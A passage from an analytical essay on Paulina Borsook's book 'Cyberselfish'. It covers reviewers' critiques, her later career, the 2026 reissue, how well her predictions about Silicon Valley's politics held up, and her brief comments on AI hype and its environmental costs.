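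Cisler, who had run a donation programme at Apple for nine years, largely agreed with Borsook in *Review of "Cyberselfish" from First Monday* (2000). In 1995 Sun Microsystems offered a server to his son's elementary school in San Jose. The school district had no full-time network manager, let alone a Unix expert, and Sun also wanted the school to pay for a much faster internet line. Cisler was relieved that the school never got the server.

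He thought she was unfair to some donors. She said the Noyce Foundation was not doing much yet, but it paid for basic education, with no technology involved, at the school where his wife taught. He suggested that other rich people held back because giving money away well is difficult and they were afraid of looking stupid.

Reviewers also brought up Bill Gates, who had given away billions by the time the book appeared and whose foundation was funding research into diseases of the poor. On the WELL, Borsook said this was a fine thing but a small part of his fortune. She did not consider Microsoft typical of high tech, and said Gates's example had not moved Larry Ellison of Oracle or John Chambers of Cisco to compete with him. Yet her own book describes how, when the local branch of United Way, an umbrella charity, ran out of money, Gates made a huge donation and Silicon Valley's rich gave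 the rest of what it needed so as not to look miserly.

All of this evidence comes from individual cases. Showing that Silicon Valley's rich were unusually stingy would require comparing the share of their wealth they gave with the share given by people of similar age and wealth elsewhere. Many of these fortunes were only a few years old and tied up in stock, so a low rate of giving in the late 1990s might only have reflected a delay. Borsook herself suggested sympathetically on the WELL that people who had got rich in technology knew how much luck was involved, and held on to their money because they might never be lucky again.

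Pountain noticed a more political point in the chapter, that these donors hoped charity would replace state funding. The later survey by Broockman and colleagues gives this some support. The founders they questioned preferred privately run social programmes to government ones, while Democratic donors preferred the reverse. But most of the founders also wanted higher taxes on the rich, so they objected more to government running the programmes than to paying for them.

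### Machines and people

Borsook writes that technolibertarians "make a philosophy out of a personality defect". Computers follow rules, she argues, so a person who learns the rules can understand, control and repair them, which nobody can do with other people. She thinks someone who is happiest when he alone controls a machine will find it hard to reconcile being an individual with taking part in society, and will be drawn to a politics that requires little of him. Pountain found this plausible, and thought she was most perceptive when illustrating it with quarrels from internet newsgroups.

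Even if Borsook is right about the psychology, that doesn't show whether libertarianism is true. A lonely programmer may support free trade for bad reasons and still be right about it. A psychological explanation can weaken the evidence from agreement, because if thousands of clever engineers would have become libertarians whatever the facts were, their number is no reason to agree with them. That would be enough for a book about a culture, but Borsook calls the outlook a defect, which implies that it is also mistaken.

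Some of Borsook's own evidence also counts against the psychological explanation. The Pasadena engineers of her childhood spent their days with machines too, yet she told Duran that they knew what government did and had a sense of social contract. On the WELL, a reader mentioned the writer Ellen Ullman's suggestion that the kind of person drawn to computers might turn to either technolibertarianism or Trotskyism. Borsook saw some truth in this, and added that in a different culture the geek's urge to tinker might produce earnest believers in good government. If the same temperament can lead to such different politics, the surrounding culture must explain most of the difference.

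Broockman and colleagues found some support for the idea that temperament matters. They asked some people whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and others whether it was fair for florists to charge more on a holiday. Among founders, 93 per cent approved of Uber's pricing and 96 per cent approved of the florists', although they had no financial stake in the flower business. Most of the public thought the florists were unfair. Computer science students at Stanford, who did not yet have companies to protect, were also less keen on regulation than biology students there.

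But the disposition the researchers found behind this was a liking for markets and entrepreneurs, and they did not measure discomfort with people. The founders also scored very low on authoritarianism, which the survey tested with questions such as whether children should be curious or well-mannered. That score doesn't suggest that they want the world to be as orderly as a computer.

In the book, Borsook called the severe form of technolibertarianism a kind of "prepolitical autism". When Duran raised this in 2025, she said, "I'm not supposed to say that anymore." She had just been wondering aloud how many of these men were on the spectrum, so she seems to have dropped the term but largely kept the idea. It was a bad idea, because she had no clinical evidence and was using a disability to explain a political opinion. Muro (2026) declares in the title of *Ciberegoísmo*, an essay on the book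 for the Argentine site Cenital, that no diagnosis explains Silicon Valley's vices. Duran suggested to Borsook that great wealth and power might be the cause. She replied that the sociologist Philip Slater had described the same endless grasping in *Wealth Addiction*, before most people had heard of Silicon Valley, and that the robber barons of the nineteenth century had not been kind men either. Her answer makes computers look less important than her original theory requires.

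### Leaving the body

Borsook was also suspicious of people who hoped to leave the body behind, as the extropians did, and called the wish to transcend being human a kind of self-loathing. Kakutani found a similar attitude in computer slang. Linux Today's *The Bee* quotes her remark that geeks called the world of flesh and blood "meatspace" or a "carbon community", and meant it as an insult. Raymond cheerfully admitted that many of his friends looked forward to uploading themselves into computers. He wrote that until this was possible they were all in meatspace together, and that even geeks never forgot it.

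Grossman, reviewing the book for Times Higher Education, found the charge of self-loathing odd, since every religion in history had aimed at transcendence. If the wish for transcendence shows self-loathing in a programmer, it should show the same in a monk. One could accept this, since some ascetics did despise their bodies, but Borsook's claim would then apply to a large part of humanity and do little to distinguish high tech.

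People can also want to escape illness and death without disliking themselves, as anyone who takes antibiotics does. Borsook might answer that uploading is different because it discards the whole body, but a man who wants a computer to preserve his mind forever must value his mind. Her accusation elsewhere in the book that libertarians are narcissistic fits him better than the charge that he dislikes himself.

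## Work after the book, the 2026 reissue and her views on AI

After *Cyberselfish* came out, people outside the industry invited Borsook to explain it. In her talk at Yale in September 2000, she told law students that Silicon Valley's founders had some right to call themselves outsiders in the 1970s and 1980s, when business school graduates wanted jobs at large corporations and getting excited about a computer made about as much sense as getting excited about a washing machine. By 2000, she said, the founders had big investors and expensive law firms behind them but still talked like rebels. She thought the attitude would last, because "regimes change, but culture perseveres". She found it odd that both presidential candidates were courting an industry that mostly "could care less" about them.

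Lee interviewed Borsook for Christianity Today in 2001, when the dot-com crash was already under way. Borsook listed the tenets of what she called high tech's religion, including that technology solves all human problems and that the market is the true test of everything. But she now put more blame on the economy as a whole. She said that companies had put their stockholders ahead of customers, employees and neighbours for twenty years, that everyone with a retirement fund had a part in this, and that high tech only exaggerated it. She hoped the crash would drive out the people who had come to get rich and leave those who liked the work.

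She had already written about the boom's effects in *How the Internet ruined San Francisco*, an essay Salon published in 1999 while the book was still in production. It is partly an elegy for the cheap, eccentric city she had known. The median price of a condominium had risen by more than 40 per cent in a year, to $410,000, and evictions were at a record high. Her old landlord in Potrero Hill could no longer leave his 1949 Ford truck on the street because somebody kept reporting it as abandoned. She argued that people who waited tables for 30 hours a week so that they could paint or organise had no place in the new San Francisco, and that newcomers with libertarian views had little reason to care.

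More than 60 readers wrote in during the first day and a half. According to Salon's *Did the Internet really ruin San Francisco?* (1999), about a third scolded her for misplaced nostalgia or for ignoring what gentrification had improved, and another third praised her. Her figures show how expensive the city had become, but not that libertarianism contributed much to it. She reported that Silicon Valley was creating nine jobs for every new home, which would have pushed up rents whatever the newcomers believed.

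Borsook's most ambitious later project was "My Life as a Ghost", a planned art installation about traumatic brain injury. She developed it in 2013 as the first artist in a new research residency at Stanford. In The Stanford Daily's *Paulina Borsook shares thoughts on her “My Life as a Ghost” project* (2013), she traced the idea to a support group in Santa Cruz, where a man whose injury was quite unlike hers said, "I don't know why I'm still here." She had felt the same since she was 14 and had thought it was one more thing wrong with her. She concluded that the feeling was neurological, and that some injured people lose the ordinary sense of belonging to their own lives.

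She wanted visitors to walk through the installation and feel this, as people feel something in a cathedral whether or not they are Christians. She planned to film other "ghosts" talking about their experience, though she called the project "art and not documentary" in My Life as Ghost's *Slideshow with Voiceover*. When the residency ended, she still needed a cinematographer, a sound designer and a lot of money.

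She later became a co-director of the Hindsight Institute with Praba Pilar. The institute seems to be at least partly a spoof of a think tank, since The Hindsight Institute's *New Co-Director!* lists her other colleagues as "Anonymous, Influencer, and Anonymous". She is also a contributing editor of In Formation, a magazine of silly and serious criticism of technology by people who work in it. Its slogan is that computers are making people easier to use. She told Duran in 2025 that the latest issue had sold out, which gave her "a tiny amount of hope" that people wanted to hear another side. One reader had written in to call the contributors tech bros and apologists for Meta because one of them worked there, but she doubted that he had read the article.

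### Whether the book ended her career

Borsook told Duran she did not know why writing *Cyberselfish* was "such a professional death sentence for me". She said it left her $65,000 in debt and that afterwards she could not publish a book or article anywhere, on technology or anything else. She wondered whether it had been a bad book. *Cyberselfish returns!*, by Duran, quotes Anna Merlan's August 2026 profile of Borsook for Mother Jones, which reported Borsook's view that the book "ruined my life" and put her under a 25-year curse.

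Duran blames the press in his foreword to the new edition, which he published as The Nerd Reich's *‘The ghost was right’* (2026). He writes that the journalism establishment had little use for a critic of "tech's wonder boys", and that writers who got Silicon Valley wrong went on to distinguished careers. He also champions Borsook, publicising the fund that her friends set up to support her and urging his readers to buy the book, and he has written a book of his own on a similar theme.

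He says *Cyberselfish* "sold poorly" but gives no figure. The paperback and the British and German editions suggest that publishers expected some demand, but they don't show that the book sold well.

The timing suggests another cause, the dot-com crash. The paperback appeared in the middle of it, in June 2001, and two web magazines that had published Borsook, Suck and Feed, shut down the same month. The crash also hurt journalists who had offended nobody, including Duran. He told Long Lead, a journalism studio, that he wrote for the San Jose Mercury News from 1998 until 2001, when the advertising ran out. He then spent two years in blue-collar jobs before going into politics.

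The crash explains why Borsook's work disappeared in 2001 better than why so little came back, because technology journalism recovered and she was also trying to sell other kinds of writing. But publishers are wary of a second book when the first sells badly, and she had chronic health problems and debts. She did not tell Duran that any editor had turned her down because of her opinions. She also didn't vanish completely, and won first place in a San Francisco Chronicle competition in 2011. The book probably did hurt her through the debt and, if Duran is right about them, the weak sales. But the main evidence that the industry's admirers shut her out is that her work disappeared after the book was published.

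### How readers found her again

A few people still remembered the book. Lovink, the media theorist who interviewed her in 2001, had called *Cyberselfish* his "personal bible" for the year of the crash. Lovink's (2015) post to the same mailing list, *Paulina Borsook on Cyberselfish, 15 years later*, placed her in California's first generation of net critics, about ten years ahead of better-known writers such as Nicholas Carr and Evgeny Morozov.

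Duran came across Borsook's name in the first chapter of *Cyberlibertarianism: The Right-Wing Politics of Digital Technology*, by the late David Golumbia. In 2025, a longtime Wired editor admitted in an essay to having missed Silicon Valley's political turn. The essay annoyed Duran so much that he posted a thread about Borsook, a Wired writer who had noticed it. He republished the thread in The Nerd Reich as *She Warned About Silicon Valley 25 Years Ago. We Ignored Her*. He asked for a profile of her in a major publication and a reissue with an introduction "by somebody famous". Readers also sent money to her fund, although he had not planned an appeal.

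Interest had started to grow before the thread. Borsook told him in October 2025 that about six months earlier she had noticed the price of used copies rising, and that academics and journalists, particularly in Europe, were seeking her out. That puts the start in spring 2025, a few months after Elon Musk began cutting federal agencies for Donald Trump. News from Washington probably did as much as any one admirer to make the book seem relevant.

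The New York Times published David Streitfeld's profile of Borsook on 27 November 2025. She told him, "It's terrible that I was right." A Teacher's View's blog post *The Writer who challenged the Tech Revolution* (2025) quotes the profile's opening and includes a 2024 poll in which more than two-thirds of Silicon Valley's residents agreed that technology companies had partly or completely lost their moral compass. According to The Nerd Reich's *Great News*, Borsook had a book deal within a few months of the profile. By the summer of 2026, she was discussing the revival on PBS (2026), and Bazylewicz's *Cyberegoiści z Doliny Krzemowej* (2026) had introduced her to readers of a Polish left-wing magazine as someone who had spotted the ideology of today's "technofascists" thirty years early.

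Tin House published the paperback on 15 September 2026, according to Duran, Plutopia News Network and a bookseller's listing. Apple's bookshop dates the e-book to 2 June, Penguin Random House dates the audiobook to 16 September, and NetGalley gives 29 September for Britain. Borsook told Plutopia that she was grateful for "being reputationally brought back from the dead" but did not trust it. She found it strange that people were celebrating work from 25 years ago when she had been the same person, trying to do things, ever since.

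### What she foresaw and what she missed

Duran calls *Cyberselfish* "a work of prophecy". In his foreword he argues that every type of person in today's headlines, from the contractor who dismantles an agency to the investor who builds a private city, "was already here in the 1990s, in miniature". He uses her division of technolibertarians into ravers, who went to Burning Man and didn't care what anyone did in bed, and gilders, conservatives who, like George Gilder, worshipped entrepreneurs. Both groups hated government. Duran counts the investor Peter Thiel among the gilders.

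Duran's best example is Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and blogger who wants to run the United States like a corporation or a monarchy. Yarvin also designed Urbit, a replacement for the internet in which people could own large tracts of the network. Duran told Borsook that this matched her passage about people who wish the world were as controllable as a computer. Yarvin fits the passage well, but he is one man, and the passage was meant to describe a whole culture.

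Her expectations varied from one year to the next, and some of them conflict.

| What Borsook expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| The industry's new rich would use their money to shape public policy (1996) | Musk spent $291 million on Trump's re-election, then led the dismantling of federal agencies |
| Technolibertarians "typically can't be bothered" with conventional politics (2000) | Their leaders finance candidates and advise the president |
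| Fear of government would help create a society with ever more surveillance (2000) | Companies hold vast records of private lives, mostly to sell advertising |
| High tech would shrink to "just one industrial sector among many" (2001) | Investment in AI alone reached about $670 billion a year |
| The crash might bring back people who loved the craft (2001) | Borsook said in 2025 that the correctives she expected never came |

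The Garrison Center's *No Virtue in “Cyberselfish”-ness*, a libertarian reply to the Times profile, quotes the second and fourth of these passages. Together they describe a culture that would keep grumbling about government from inside an ordinary industry, far from the takeover that Duran says she predicted. The 1996 essay is closer to what happened, but it also contains her least successful forecast, that the United States might run out of new intellectual property within 20 or 30 years unless it invested more public money. The 30 years ended in 2026. The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* cites a Wall Street Journal comparison of one year's AI investment, all of it private, with earlier national investments. The newspaper could find only one that took a larger share of the economy, the Louisiana Purchase. Borsook's forecast was about what would happen without more public research,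 though she could reply that decades of it made the AI investment possible.

Borsook was right about surveillance, though not entirely about its cause. She expected the cypherpunks' fear of the state to make surveillance worse, because they paid so little attention to what companies did. But advertisers built most of the surveillance system, and the encryption the cypherpunks fought for now protects people from some of it.

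The industry changed parties quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a book about a lasting culture. The New Republic reports that 98 per cent of the technology industry's donations went to Democrats in 2020. By late 2025, according to the campaign group Public Citizen, nearly three-quarters of its political spending went to Republicans. These totals reflect a few very large donors, Musk above all, so they are poor evidence of what most engineers think. Some people attribute the change to the Biden administration's attempts to regulate the industry and break up its largest firms. In *Gilded Rage*, Krugman raised this explanation with the journalist Jacob Silverman and noted Silverman's view that the companies had done well under Biden and that the move to the right had begun earlier.

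Either account is compatible with Borsook's. She always said that the mindset could exist in either party, and the founders whom Broockman and colleagues surveyed in 2017 were Democrats who disliked regulation and unions. People like that might well change sides when their own party began to regulate them. But a reader in 2000 could not have predicted from her book when this would happen, or that their new allies would favour tariffs and immigration controls.

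Borsook gives herself less credit than Duran does. She told him she had not thought the book was far ahead of its time. She had written down what was in front of her, and it baffled her that others had missed it. In his foreword, Duran suggests that perhaps only a "ghost", someone who had nearly died and knew how much people need one another, could have seen it clearly. However, Barbrook and Cameron had noticed much the same thing in 1995.

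### Is libertarianism to blame?

In December 2025, the critic who had panned *Cyberselfish* for Reason in 2000 revisited it in the magazine with *The Cyberselfish Revival Shows Libertarianism Continues To Be Misunderstood*. He argued that it took no special foresight in 2000 to see that technology would reshape the world, and that the industry's links with libertarianism were already well known. Wired founder Rossetto had co-written a New York Times Magazine cover story on libertarianism in 1971. The Garrison Center adds that several books had already attacked the internet boom, including Clifford Stoll's *Silicon Snake Oil*.

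This shows that Borsook was not alone in her warning, but a common warning can still be correct. The same point is hard to reconcile with Reason's main argument, that her complaints about the industry have almost nothing to do with libertarian ideas. If everyone knew in 2000 that those ideas were popular in technology, it was reasonable to ask what effect they had.

Reason's critic makes a strong case about the present day, though. He is alarmed by the industry's support for Trump and by companies that process information for the state, and he notes that libertarians oppose both the surveillance and Trump's hostility to trade and immigration. He thinks "tech fascism", Duran's own phrase, is closer to what Borsook and Duran are complaining about. He is less convincing on private data collection, which he regards as mostly a voluntary exchange for free services. Many people don't know what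 data they are handing over, and companies also learn about them from other people.

He also rejects the claim that Proposition 13, the 1978 limit on property taxes, starved California's government. He writes that state spending, adjusted for inflation, has more than quadrupled since then, while the population has not quite doubled. But the measure cut local taxes, and the state took over part of the cost of schools and other services. That change explains part of the rise in state spending, and the rise does not show that local services were as good as before.

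Borsook told Duran that technology executives were "kowtowing to Trump" out of duty to their share price, and that she would call them "amoral" more than immoral. Reason's critic conceded that this point was thoughtful, since the economist Milton Friedman had argued that a company's main responsibility is to its shareholders. But the explanation does little to support her original argument, because an oil company or a bank would flatter a vindictive president for the same reason, and understanding why doesn't require studying programmers' personalities.

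A company that sells software to the army, lobbies against privacy laws and complains about wasteful government still fits much of Borsook's description. That description allows for inconsistency, since technolibertarians' dependence on public money was what first puzzled her. But it leaves out the wish to run the state. Her technolibertarians wanted government to leave them alone, while Yarvin wants someone like them in charge of it. "Technolibertarian" still describes how many such companies feel about rules that bind them, but it poorly describes people who want more power over everyone else. KQED, the Bay Area public broadcaster, lists some of the names now used for this kind of politics, including "techno-feudalism" and "authoritarian technocracy".

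### What she has said about AI

Borsook has said little in public about artificial intelligence, and most of it extends her older complaints. In a statement to Streitfeld, reproduced in The Nerd Reich's *Tech critic Paulina Borsook profiled in New York Times*, she listed signs that the culture she had seen coming had arrived, including that "the environmental impacts of A.I. are waved away" and that surveillance had become a "default shrugged-off business practice". Her point about the environment was indifference, as it had been when she wrote about polluting factories in 1996.

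She discussed the subject at more length with Plutopia in 2026. According to the hosts' summary, the conversation covered the hype around AI, "AI slop" (the flood of low-quality machine-made text and pictures), and the social and environmental harm caused by generating it. The summary does not separate her opinions from theirs on each of these. Scepticism about hype would be consistent with her other remarks. She told Duran that from her first job in the industry she had thought of technology as infrastructure, like water or electricity, and "not worth fetishizing".

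She doesn't object to every use of AI. According to the same summary, she praised "Greenland Defense Front", a satirical video made with AI, as a rare case of the technology serving artists who stayed firmly in control. This fits the standard in her 1995 essay on art and information, under which the choice of tool matters less than who makes the decisions.

Borsook appears to have taken no public position on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) or on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2025, Duran described people in technology who dream of a post-human world "where everything is eaten by AI" and asked her what lay behind their lack of humanity. She talked about empathy and first-person shooter games, and did not mention AI.
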